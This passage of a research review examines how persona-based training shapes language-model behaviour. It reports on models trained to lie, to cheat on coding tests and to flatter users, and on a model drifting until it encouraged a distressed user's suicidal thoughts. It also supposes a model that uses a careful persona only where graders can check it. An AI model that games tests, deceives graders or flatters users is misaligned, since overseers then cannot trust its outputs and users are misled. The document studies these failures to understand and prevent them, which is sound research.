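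Telling the model that it was playing a deceiver did not change the results in a consistent direction either. Inoculation could explain this, since a model that lies when told to play a liar is only following instructions.

A model that gives false answers after training may not be lying, which makes many of these experiments hard to interpret. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) shows that models trained to lie often fail to hold the beliefs they supposedly contradict. A post about the paper reports that in most of the seven families of models surveyed, there was only limited evidence that the models held those beliefs. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may still represent the sky as blue, may now represent it as green, or may have learned only to produce the sentence. Honesty training can correct only the first case. In the second, an honest persona would still call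 the sky green, so the model needs to learn the right facts.

### The context in which a model trains

Two studies from late 2026 help explain why the effects of some training spread widely and others do not. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, which affects its behaviour in every context, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training in a context close to the default persona should therefore change behaviour everywhere, while training in a distant context should have mostly local effects.

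Researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and cheating on coding tests. For each behaviour, they trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, for 120 models in all. They defined narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. To measure how far a prompt was from the default, they ran the original model on 10,000 web texts with each prompt, averaged its activations, and compared the averages.

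The further a prompt was from the default, the narrower the learned behaviour tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. For example, the goblin behaviour spread widely when the model had trained as "a helpful assistant". This correlation could have other causes, so the researchers also changed the distance directly. Before training the behaviour under a "playful" prompt, they trained the model to give the same replies under that prompt as under another one. The table shows the resulting distance from the default and the narrowness of three behaviours, in percentage points.

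| Replies matched to | Distance | Goblins | Agreeing with errors | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| The default persona | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| An "amnesiac" persona | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| A "competitor" persona | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |

Bringing the playful prompt close to the default made all three behaviours spread more, though goblins still appeared mostly under the playful prompt. The distance between the prompts may not measure personas specifically, because any unusual prompt changes the activations, even one unrelated to character.

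The results suggest another explanation of inoculation. A request for insecure code may limit the spread of misalignment because it moves the training away from the default persona, whether or not it makes the bad behaviour innocent. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train on insecure code under an odd prompt that doesn't excuse it. If the misalignment still didn't spread, moving the training away from the default persona might be enough to contain it.

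The four behaviours don't include factual accuracy, but if accuracy follows the same pattern, developers should train for truthfulness with the assistant's ordinary prompt and keep any necessary training on falsehoods in contexts very different from it. Zhao and colleagues also tested a training penalty for changes to a chosen persona's replies. In reinforcement learning, the penalty reduced cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

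### Predicting the spread

Behaviour also spreads between subjects, and *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* gives a formula for the regular pattern mentioned earlier. Its authors, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, fitted it to five models that they had fine-tuned to give unsafe advice or to flatter users:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For most pairs of subjects, all five models fell close to one line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned in the first place.

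The slope β depended on which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. When they trained models to give unsafe medical advice and tested them on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. If α is 0 and 98% of a model's medical advice is unsafe, the formula gives a rate of unsafe do-it-yourself advice of 90% for the first slope and 78% for the second. Flattery, by contrast, was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject, whichever layers they trained.

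Alpaca improved on the categories of TruthfulQA missing from its training, so truthfulness may generalize more like flattery does. Its small gain on BigBench, however, suggests that truthfulness generalizes less beyond a single benchmark. Mukherjee and colleagues cite the Alpaca result as an example of surprising generalization but do not test truthfulness themselves. Their method would suit such a test well, because measuring many models at different stages of training would show whether a small gain on new questions was due to weak learning or limited generalization.

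The effect of bad answers also depends on the rest of the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on datasets that were half ordinary chat and half bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice. Only one model became noticeably misaligned, in 18% of its replies. Ordinary replies are evidence of an ordinary character, so the most likely character may have been one who is reliable except on a single subject. In the same way, the accurate answers in a large dataset would limit the harm from a few false ones.

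The mechanism also works in the other direction. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 200 harmless examples, which completely suppressed the misalignment. Harmless examples could do this even when they were unrelated to the original problem. So a small amount of good training can have a wide effect, at least when it restores a character the model had before.

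Even a trait that spreads to every subject may not last through a long conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in activation space that tracks how Assistant-like a model's current persona is. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant persona while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activations within a safe range along this direction reduced the problem. If truthfulness is part of the Assistant persona, it could also fade as a model drifts, which might help explain why a long conversation about chakras reversed Gemma's answers on that subject.

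### Behaviour that no persona explains

The main objection to applying any persona account to assistants is that, as developers extend reinforcement learning, an assistant's behaviour might depend less on characters from pretraining and more on whatever scores highly in training. Reinforcement learning has already taught networks that started from random parameters to play chess and Go better than any human, without seeing any human games. Their skill can't come from a persona, because they had no human text to learn one from.

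Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility, in which training creates a simple mechanism that chooses between personas. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the mechanism could try different personas and keep whichever worked best, even though none of them had engagement as a goal. Similarly, a model rewarded for convincing its graders might use a careful persona on questions they could check and a confident but mistaken one on the rest.

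Marks and colleagues reply that training probably favours reusing personas. Pretraining has already given the language model a flexible ability to simulate people who pursue goals, and nearly all post-training consists of conversations that a helpful and knowledgeable person could plausibly have. Adapting that ability is easier than building a new one, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. They add that developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025 and that, in their experience, the persona selection model did not become a worse guide to how assistants behave. They call this an intuitive impression and accept that the persona selection model could become much less useful as training grows.

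The direct evidence is mixed on whether post-training can add what pretraining did not supply. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining text, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Most features found in base models survive post-training, and in one case less than 1% of a post-trained model's features were new. But the new features that researchers have found often concern behaviours such as refusal and responses to false information, so truthfulness may be one of the areas where post-training adds something new.

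Some errors also look more like trained habits than a persona's traits. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model represents the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as someone who answers "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. If so, the persona account could explain the error. But a trained reflex could produce the same behaviour, and training on TruthfulQA might have taught Alpaca a similar habit.
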